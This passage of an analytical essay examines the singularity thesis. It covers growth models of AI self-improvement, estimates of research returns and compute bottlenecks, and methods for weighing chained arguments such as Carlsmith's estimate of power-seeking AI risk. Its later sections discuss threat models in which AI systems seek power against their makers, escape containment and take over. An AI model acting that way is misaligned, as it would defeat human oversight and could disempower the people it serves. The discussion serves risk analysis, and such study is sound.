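Here k and c are constants, and b measures how fast research gets harder as the software improves. Each time A doubles, the next doubling needs 2ᵇ times as much research as the last, but there is twice as much AI labour to do it. If b is 0.8, the next doubling needs 1.74 times as much research and takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If b is 1.25, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 19 per cent longer.

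The returns parameter r is 1 divided by b. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| b | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold rise | Millionfold rise | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 13% less time | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same time | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 19% more time | 25 years | 164 years | Never |

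In the top row, every doubling needs 74 per cent more research than the one before, and growth still accelerates. Sevilla raised this possibility against Thorstad.

Growth in the top row is also less explosive than it looks. With b at 0.8, a thousandfold rise in A, or about ten doublings, only quadruples the growth rate, so an explosion needs a long run of doublings. If something stopped the process after the first ten, people would have seen progress speed up a good deal, but not explode.

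Earlier arguments about acceleration had difficulty quantifying intelligence. This model avoids that problem by measuring software by how much research it can do, but that means it isn't a model of intelligence. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He thinks it may still be a useful lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Advocates of a singularity need the further premise that a vast supply of competent AI labour would lead to minds far more intelligent than ours.

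These models come from economics. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose 2023 paper Sevilla cited, applied one to the whole economy. In their model, growth can be hyperbolic despite strong diminishing returns if AI can do most useful work and a growing economy can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that this would be an economic singularity, which is a different subject. He also distinguished *accelerating* growth from *accelerated* growth. An economy whose growth rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent a year and stays there has accelerated growth, but its growth is no longer accelerating.

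The distinction is a good one, and it refutes any argument that goes directly from a richer economy to superintelligence. But it doesn't refute the equation. For both software and the output of goods, diminishing returns fail to prevent hyperbolic growth because the thing that grows also does the research.

### A place for each reason

To include all of Thorstad's reasons, the model must allow for the possibility that doubling the software's efficiency doesn't double the amount of research done. Suppose it multiplies research by 2ˢ, where s is 1 in the simple version. Growth then accelerates only if s is greater than b, or equivalently if s × r is greater than 1. The table shows where each of the five reasons fits in the model.

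| Reason | Place in the model | What would make it fatal to a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | The prior, outside the equations | Nothing, since it only sets the starting odds |
| Good ideas become harder to find | b | b at or above s |
| Bottlenecks | The part of research that nobody can speed up | A part that never shrinks |
| Physical constraints | A ceiling on A | A ceiling only a few doublings away |
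| Intelligence lags behind computing power | s | s at or below b |

Rising difficulty and lagging intelligence are two sides of one inequality, because runaway growth depends on whether s exceeds b. Neither is enough to rule it out alone. A sceptic who shows that b is 0.7 and s is 0.6 has refuted runaway growth, but it would still be possible with b at 0.7 if s were 1, or with s at 0.6 if b were 0.5.

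Some of the reasons in Thorstad's list overlap, as noted earlier, so the same effect should not be counted twice when setting these numbers. A value of b estimated from the chip industry already includes the effect of the limits of heat and size, so those limits should not also lower the ceiling. A value estimated from chess ratings already includes the lag of performance behind computing power, so that lag should not also lower s.

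The record of Moore's law gives a value for b. Research effort rose eighteenfold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three millionfold at a steady rate. For growth to stay steady in this model, effort has to rise in proportion to Aᵇ. So b is the logarithm of 18 divided by the logarithm of three million, or about 0.19, which makes r about 5.

That would imply a very sharp acceleration if a computer with a million times the transistors were worth a million researchers. It isn't worth that many, but this is a claim about s. The case against acceleration therefore rests almost entirely on Thorstad's separate point that intelligence rises much more slowly than transistor counts.

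### Copies of one good researcher

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, replied to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). The empirical half of the paper includes a model similar to the one above. By default, the model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in line with the effective computing power available to run them, so s is 1.

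A reader of the draft objected that running a second AI system is not like hiring a second person, who would bring different training and ideas, because the second AI is a clone of the first. Companies have also had to increase computing power exponentially to get steady gains in a model's accuracy.

Kirk-Giannini answered the point about accuracy by saying that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel, not all on the same one. As for the clones, if Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory, were duplicated, the copies would start out identical but could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers do. The thousandth copy would also be as good as the first, whereas a company that hires people has to settle for weaker candidates as it hires more.

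The reader accepted this for a few copies. But a company staffed entirely by copies of Ava would have all of Ava's blind spots and no one to challenge them.

A moderate amount of groupthink would be enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. If doubling the number of Avas raised useful research by only 62 per cent, s would be 0.7. With b at 0.8, each doubling of the software would then take 7 per cent longer than the last, instead of 13 per cent less time.

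But people also duplicate each other's work, and estimates of r from human research already include that waste. The objection therefore lowers s only if a thousand Avas would duplicate more work than a thousand different people do. That seems likely if the copies stay identical and much less likely if their owner trains them differently, which would take some resources but is possible.

### Estimates of r

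One can estimate r for a field by dividing the growth rate of its output by the growth rate of its research effort. If a program's efficiency improves 10 per cent a year while research effort grows 5 per cent, r is about 2. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for five kinds of software and then fitted statistical models that allow for noise in the data.

| Software | r from the fitted model | 90% range | r from dividing growth rates |
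|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Learning from fewer trials | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (optimizing plans) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Four of the five central estimates of r are above 1, which seems to favor the advocates. The exception is the chess engine, whose r is slightly below 1, and it has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its progress. Each of the other fields has only one figure for progress, an average doubling time over several years. The whole range lies above 1 only for logical constraints.

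*Rebooting the Singularity* relied on these estimates. The reader who had objected to the cloned researchers also checked the draft against the estimates and reported two mistakes. The draft gave the bottom of the range for computer vision as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and it gave r for linear programming as 1.51, while the fitted model gives 1.08. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the draft needed correcting but said the 1.51 was deliberate. He had meant to use the simpler growth-rate figures throughout, and the error was instead a 1.58 elsewhere that should have been 1.66.

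The choice of column matters more than the slips. With r at 1.51, each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the last, and with r at 1.08 only about 5 per cent less. Kirk-Giannini distrusted the fitted models because their results depend on modelling choices. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had already argued that dividing growth rates has the same weakness and others besides. The chess engine result supports this, since dividing growth rates gives nearly three times the fitted value, so the column with the lower figures is safer to use.

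For all four fields with little data, the measure of research effort is the number of people publishing papers, which leaves out the computers they used. If experiments on bigger machines produced part of the progress, true effort grew faster than the head count, and the estimates of r are too high in all four fields.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count computers as well as staff as research effort. They estimate that this combined effort was tripling every year at leading AI companies. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, was also tripling every year, so r is about 1, on the border. They list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. These estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of the work. With the same growth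 in effort, r would be between about 0.4 and 2.1.

### What nobody can speed up

If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose a research project takes nine months of thinking and programming and one month of waiting for a training run. If the thinking and programming became a hundred times faster, the project would take 1.09 months, which is about nine times faster than before. If they became a million times faster, the project would still take at least a month because of the training run.

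We can add such a bottleneck to the case where b is 0.8 by assuming that the first doubling takes twelve months, of which 1.2 can never shrink, and that the rest shrinks by 13 per cent with each doubling. The first twenty doublings then take eight and a half years instead of seven and a quarter. The doubling time levels off at about five weeks, which rules out the infinite growth of a mathematical singularity. But at that pace the software would still improve about a thousandfold every year.

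Advocates reply that researchers can often find a way around a bottleneck. In a bakery with one oven, ten more bakers won't produce more bread, but they might think of things to sell that don't need an oven. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output.

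For AI, the question is whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computers to experiment on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, better software alone can cause an explosion whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, the explosion dies out unless ideas become so much *easier* to find that a fixed human staff could have started it without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, and nothing in the history of research suggests it.

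They then estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and computing can easily replace each other. But AI models were growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. Experiments of that size became more expensive relative to salaries. Using their cost instead gives an elasticity of about zero, which means extra labour cannot make up for a lack of experiments.

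These two results come from the same 27 observations, so they aren't independent evidence for the two models. The data aren't enough to show which model is right, partly because the companies don't publish how much computing goes into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of the computing used for training, at every company and in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

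Human labour can also be a bottleneck if some research tasks remain beyond AI. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology makes AI research cheaper and also shrinks this bottleneck by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share fell from a tenth to a twentieth, the greatest possible gain would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. The model leaves out any shortage of computers, so it addresses only the version of the bottleneck objection that concerns human thinking.

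Software progress can also be uneven. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work where results are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. During a spurt, an observer would measure accelerating progress and could easily mistake it for the beginning of an explosion.

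All these calculations hold the stock of computers fixed, which is the usual way to ask whether software improvements alone could produce explosive growth. In practice, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. That eases the computing bottleneck, though more slowly than a software improvement could, because people have to build the factories and power stations.

### How short a generation can get

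The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems arrive in generations, and Ord argues that this difference matters a great deal. He calls the time from one improved system to the next the *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for an AI that rewrites its own instructions and tools, to months for training a new model, to decades for inventing a new way to print chips.

If the gain is the square of the current level, the continuous version of the model leads to infinity. If the gains come in separate generations instead, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The level rises very fast, but it is still finite after any number of generations. If each generation takes some minimum time, however short, only a limited number can fit into a year, so no rule of this sort can reach infinity by a fixed date.

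If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Even if each adds only 1 to the level, the level grows without limit in that time, so shorter generations can produce a singularity without larger gains. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a model of this type in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's version.

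Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but *without* a singularity is the normal case, since nobody expects to train a new AI model in an arbitrarily short time. He sketches a plausible history in four phases. Software first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the time between generations. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off near a ceiling.

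Only the second of those phases fits the singularity thesis, and how long it lasts depends on how short generations can become. A drop from six months to six days would be a speed-up of about thirtyfold. That might well be enough for a break in history, but growth would accelerate only while it moved from one steady rate to another. This is much like the accelerated growth that Thorstad distinguished from accelerating growth.

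Ord's paper is also a warning that whether growth looks like a singularity can depend on what is measured. Suppose someone tracks how long an AI system works between mistakes. As the system goes from one mistake in a hundred tasks to one in a thousand and then to none, that time approaches infinity, while the success rate rises only from 99 per cent to 100. A chart of the time between mistakes would show a singularity, even though the system had only eliminated its last few errors on one kind of task.

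Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more hopeful about measurement. They model the growth of capability as proportional to its current level raised to a power p, and prove that runaway growth requires p to be above 1. In the simple model p is 2 − b, so this is the same as requiring b to be below 1. (Ord calls this exponent r, so his r of 1.2 is the same case as the r of 1.25 above.) Jafari and his coauthors propose that companies estimate p from their own records and use it to certify that growth is safe.

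Ord objects that any such test covers only a limited stretch of the curve. A process can look tame over that stretch and explode later, or look explosive and then slow down. He is right, and von Foerster's population curve is an example of the second case. Jafari and colleagues' proposal is sturdier because it relies on limits on electricity, cooling and the rate at which chips can move data. A cap on a building's power supply limits whatever runs inside it, even if estimates of p are wrong.

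### The weak thesis and the strong one

*Rebooting the Singularity* distinguishes a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. Roughly, the strong version requires the sustained accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes, while the weak version requires only a period of very rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it, and faces weaker objections.

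The two can be far apart in this model. If b is 1.25, r is 0.8 and the strong version is false. Suppose the software has been doubling once a year, and then AI researchers increase research input tenfold. The next doubling takes about five weeks, and each one after that takes 19 per cent longer than the last. Growth slows from the first day, yet the software doubles six times in the first year, a 64-fold improvement, and more than five years pass before the pace falls back to one doubling a year.

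So a critic who proves that r is below 1 has refuted the strong thesis but not the weak one. Likewise, evidence that AI has made research several times faster directly supports the weak thesis but does little to settle whether the strong one is true. A single jump in speed is about equally likely whether r is 0.8 or 1.25, so its likelihood ratio between those values is about 1.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same criticisms, divides the question in a similar way. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. That position is reasonable, provided its holders don't also draw the strong version's conclusions. For example, a 64-fold gain in efficiency would provide a great deal of cheap labour, but it might not produce anything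 as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

Progress could also be rapid in some abilities and not in others. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and these are useful for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in all abilities in the near term. A loop that needs only the narrow abilities could keep running while AI's judgment in business or politics improved at an ordinary pace.

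### What the evidence of 2026 measures

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, growth accelerates only if those 4.5 points also double the amount of research done, which means roughly 15 per cent more research per point.

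They estimated the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models 16 points apart. When the first came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A little over a year later, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, so doubling the software would raise research by only about 47 per cent. In the model, this means s is roughly 0.6, but it needs to be above 1.

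The fourfold gain is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' impressions, and it covers their labour but not the computing that research also needs. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent a point.

Two other adjustments go the opposite way. If the whole fourfold gain from AI came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, which is over the threshold. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the original 9 per cent would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The calculation gives better support for the loop getting stronger than for it not yet being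 self-sustaining, because plausible changes in the inputs move the result across the threshold.

The table sets out the main evidence they collected, with the part of the model that each item bears on.

| Evidence | Who supplied it | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers report a fourfold gain in productivity | Anthropic | s |
| Code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | s, loosely |
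| AI beat people at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic | The share of tasks only people can do |
| Coding assistance took 100 times its former share of research computing after six months | OpenAI | s, and the growth of research effort |
| Technical workers report gains of 1.4 to 2 times | METR | s |
| Algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones | Hans Gundlach and colleagues | r, and the bottleneck in computing |

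The first three items are far from independent. They describe the same staff and largely the same models at one company, which has an interest in its products looking capable. They could also share an error. If AI encourages engineers to produce more code than anyone needs, the engineers will feel more productive and the amount of code will rise, although research may hardly speed up. OpenAI's figure comes from a different company, but it measures how much the company uses AI, so a fashion for coding assistants would raise it even without a real gain. METR's survey is the most independent of the five items that favour acceleration, and it shows the smaller effect.

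The most important evidence on the other side is the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until somebody built a bigger computer to run it on. AI researchers with a fixed stock of machines would then accumulate ideas they couldn't use, and the software would reach a limit that doesn't show up in the historical estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues mention a less gloomy explanation, that people looked for algorithms suited to large computers because they knew large computers were coming. Researchers limited to today's machines might look for algorithms that suit those machines, and find them.

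Forecasts add less evidence than they seem to. In August 2025, experts consulted by METR gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029, and a group of practised forecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Clark also helped publish Anthropic's figures on code and research decisions, so counting both those figures and his forecast counts much of the same evidence twice. The forecasts also concern different events, because a system could build its successor without each successor taking less time to build than the last.

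Nearly all the new evidence for acceleration therefore concerns s, the help that AI gives to research. That number has clearly risen, and a sceptic who wrote before 2025 that AI did nothing for its own development would have to withdraw the claim. There is much less new evidence about b, or about whether thinking can replace experiments, and these determine whether the result is a burst of progress or runaway growth.

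Better evidence would be fairly easy to gather. A company could randomly assign extra AI labour to some research teams and extra computing to others, and see which teams got further. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier option of asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, while doubling both would achieve a great deal, then computing is a bottleneck, and a million Avas would spend most of their time waiting for computing time.

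## How to structure an evaluation of many arguments

The growth model represented each of Thorstad's reasons in an equation. Most cases built from many reasons have no such equation, so evaluating them requires a more general method. The methods in use tend to be biased in different directions, and it helps to know the likely bias of each.

### Multiplying the steps

One method is to split a claim into linked premises, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to a related question, whether AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means, roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

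The table lists Carlsmith's six premises, his probability for each, and the probability that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave in his critique, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The last column shows what Carlsmith's overall probability would be if he adopted Soares's figure for that premise alone.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total after the change |
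|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% | 7% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 6% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than tempting versions that would | 40% | 90% | 12% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 8% |
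| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 12% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | |

The two totals differ by a factor of thirteen, and the table shows that most of the difference comes from the third and fifth premises. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for just those two, his total would rise to 27 per cent. People who had heard only the totals, 5 and 69 per cent, would not know which premises to argue about.

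The best defence of explicit steps is that they help people find where they disagree. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 per cent, later thought 4 was nearer, and could see that he differed mainly because he was more hopeful about remedies. The comparison with Soares is less exact. Soares chose his numbers quickly and had a slightly different kind of AI in mind, so some of his disagreement with Carlsmith may be about definitions.

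Carlsmith treated the 5 per cent as a rough estimate. His low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 it had risen above 10 per cent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that nobody should use this method. He calls the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online guide to the objection, Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and so at most 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and his chance of the nomination on prediction markets was 75 per cent, whereas Silver's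 figures implied at most 25 per cent.

The likely mistake was a failure to imagine what passing four stages would show about the candidate. Some invented numbers give an idea of its size. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise he was a weak one, who would pass each stage 40 per cent of the time. His chance of passing the first stage was then 45 per cent, and six stages at 45 per cent multiply to 0.8 per cent. But the correct figure is

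0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 per cent

which is about seven times as high. After he passes four stages, the chance that he is a strong candidate has risen to 74 per cent, and his chance of passing the last two is 64 per cent. Someone still using 45 per cent for each would say 20.

A chain of stages can also leave out alternative routes. For example, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. People also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

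Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate was low because he had split his argument into many premises. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50 per cent, which gives the conclusion a probability of 1.6 per cent with six premises and 12.5 per cent with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by compressing his argument into three premises, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence that he avoided the bias, since he had tried to keep his figures consistent. Soares's own estimate fell from 77 per cent with three premises to 69 per cent with six, which he took as a sign that he had not fully escaped the bias either.

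Carlsmith had also estimated the probabilities of the ways things could go well, which came to 95 per cent. Soares pointed out that this is no check on the original estimate, because it is the same argument in reverse. A real check would list what humanity needs in order to survive, and he suggested at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

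Carlsmith replied that survival does not need all three. For example, people might manage with less time. In his view, every argument has a true degree of linkage, and the skill lies in finding it. Some outcomes really do require several unlikely events, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. When a hidden factor connects several premises, he thinks it should become a premise itself. For example, a forecaster could have asked first whether Trump was an effective campaigner, as in the calculation with two kinds of candidate.

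I think Carlsmith is right about structure, but Soares's check is still worth doing. Someone who accepted both lists would give 5 per cent to Carlsmith's catastrophe and 22.5 per cent to Soares's survival, leaving 72.5 per cent for futures that fit neither list. A remainder that large suggests that one of the lists includes unnecessary conditions or treats connected steps as independent.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman estimated the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. After Yudkowsky used this estimate as an especially bad example, Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He answered that his probabilities were conditional, that there was only one serious route to revival, and that he had decided beforehand how high the final probability must be for him to sign up. He added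 that businesses often estimate sales this way, by asking what share of people get through each step towards a purchase, and do much better than with a single guess.

But a business can count how many customers reach each step, and there are no past singularities to count. Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine that three surprising things have happened and then judge the fourth as if you had seen them. His first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone gave cryonics a 75 per cent chance of failing.

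### Trees and alternative routes

A fault tree, unlike a simple chain, can show alternative routes to an outcome. The outcome to be explained is at the top, and the events that could produce it are below, joined by gates. An AND gate requires all the events beneath it, and an OR gate requires only one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1975 study of nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

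Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a catastrophe that follows from self-improving AI. Six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- somebody builds an AI that can start the process
- attempts to contain it fail
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it does not develop safe goals by itself
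- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones

The second condition can be met by an AI of new design, an emulated brain or something else, so at this point the tree divides into alternatives. The emulation branch has its own AND gate, because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running it.

In some places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One of these joins four kinds of safety measure that designers might build into an AI. Suppose that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of failing. If any one of the four is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, disaster requires all four to fail, which has a 0.8 per cent chance. If safety requires all four, a single failure is enough for disaster, and the chance rises to 76 per cent. Finding out which gate is right would therefore matter more than any plausible adjustment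 to the 30 per cent. Barrett and Baum suggest giving a probability to each possibility. At even odds between the two gates, the chance of failure is about 38 per cent, which is far from the figure for either gate.

They put no numbers into their tree, because too many were highly uncertain. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) later used the tree to examine a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed, among other things, about whether an AI might develop values that people would approve of. That question has its own place in the tree, so one can change its estimate without changing the others. Differences in expert judgment had a large effect on the estimated risk.

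In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala accepts the criticism that the usual story of AI catastrophe contains too many specific details. In that story, a research group builds an AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala therefore lists alternatives for each part: how large an advantage the AI has, how capable it must be before it turns on people, where its abilities come from, how it gains its freedom and whether there is one AI or several. The main options alone, with a high and a low threshold for turning on people, give 96 combinations.

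These scenarios make a catastrophe more likely than the usual story alone would suggest, but many of them don't support the singularity thesis. In one of Sotala's examples, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is profitable, until they cannot take them back.

Splitting a claim into alternatives can also inflate an estimate as easily as splitting it into stages can shrink one. By Soares's calculation, six routes at a "reasonably uncertain" 50 per cent each give 98 per cent. Adding the probabilities inflates the estimate further. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) notes that his four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage do not exclude one another. If each had a 20 per cent chance, adding them would give 80 per cent. The correct figure is 59 per cent if they are independent, and it could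 be as low as 20 per cent if they all depend on the same thing.

Connections of this kind multiply quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five uncertain quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form forty-five, and that most current risk models assume independence, usually without justification. One remedy is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that gives each event a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. This makes dependence explicit, but an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities.

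A standard Bayesian network also cannot represent an intelligence explosion, because an intelligence explosion is a loop and the network cannot contain loops. Someone evaluating the singularity thesis can use a tree for most of the argument, but needs something like the growth model for the part about acceleration. The experts whom Jackson and colleagues brought together did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk.

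### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Chains and trees both put everything into a single model. In the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), co-founder Holden Karnofsky called this *sequence thinking* and contrasted it with *cluster thinking*. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several points of view, working out what each implies one should do, and giving more weight to the views least likely to change with further information.

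Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people to colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then cuts the space charity's figure by 95 per cent because it is speculative, and by a further 75, 80 and 95 per cent for other doubts. The cuts divide the figure by 8,000, but it is still higher than the vaccine charity's because the number of future lives was so large. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity, but chooses the vaccine charity because expert opinion, the quality of the organization and the record of similar charities all favour it.

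Cluster thinking therefore limits the weight of any one line of reasoning. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good. This may seem arbitrary, but likelihood ratios have a similar limit once we allow for mistakes. Suppose an argument would certainly come out in favour of a claim if the claim were true and, if the reasoning is sound, would do so only one time in 1,000 if the claim were false. There is also a 20 per cent chance of a hidden mistake that would make it come out in favour either way. Its ratio is

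1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 5

Changing the 1,000 to a million leaves the ratio at 5, but reducing the chance of a mistake to 2 per cent would raise it to almost 50. Karnofsky similarly advises people who want to persuade a cluster thinker to make their argument less uncertain, because showing that it has no obvious flaw will not be enough.

Karnofsky also criticizes long chains, but for making the answer too high, whereas Yudkowsky criticizes them for making it too low. The economist Robin Hanson once based a decision to sign up for cryonics on ten propositions, each of which he thought 50 to 80 per cent likely. If he had overlooked an eleventh condition with a tiny probability, his total would be far too high. Both critics are right, because a missing condition makes the answer too high and a missing route or connection makes it too low. We therefore can't correct chains by always adjusting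 their answers in the same direction.

Cluster thinking is hard for other people to check. Karnofsky admits that he sometimes sees no problem with an argument but still gives it little weight, and that he finds it difficult to explain how he balances one view against another. A cluster thinker can also count the same evidence twice without noticing, for instance by counting both the charities' records and the opinion the experts formed by looking at those records.

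Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for making decisions, but says it often leaves one without a definite belief about anything beyond the decision itself. He prefers sequence thinking for discussion and for understanding a subject deeply. The singularity thesis is a claim to believe or disbelieve, so cluster thinking is more useful here for testing an answer than for finding one.

### A procedure and a late bridge

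The procedure below uses the structure of fault trees and the arithmetic of likelihood ratios. Its last step is based on Karnofsky's distrust of any single line of reasoning.

1. Fix one version of the claim.
2. List what the claim needs, and attach each reason to the premise it supports or attacks.
3. Mark each reason as linked, convergent, alternative or a restatement.
4. Weigh each reason given those you have already counted.
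5. Search the other side with equal effort.
6. Take away each group of reasons that could fail together, and see what changes.

Suppose a city plans to open a new bridge on 1 June, and you want to know whether it will open late. "Late" might mean that cars cannot cross on that day or that workers have not finished the cycle lane, and you choose the first meaning. You think the chances are even before you find four reasons to expect a delay. Each ratio is for that reason considered alone.

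- The contractor's progress report puts the deck eight weeks behind schedule (3).
- A bus driver says that the bus company has postponed its new route over the bridge (2).
- A newspaper headline announces that the bridge is weeks behind (3).
- The same driver says that the company has stopped training people for the route (2).

Multiplying all four gives 36, or a 97 per cent chance that the bridge will be late.

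To open on time, the bridge needs a finished deck, a safety certificate and roads leading up to it. The report and the headline concern the deck. The driver's remarks concern the opening as a whole, since the bus company might have heard about a problem with any of the three. Nothing on the list concerns the certificate in particular, so it would be good to look for evidence about that next.

Attaching reasons to premises takes more care when someone else wrote the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's six, with a warning that the two sets are closely related but not identical. Evidence for a reworded premise may not fully support the original.

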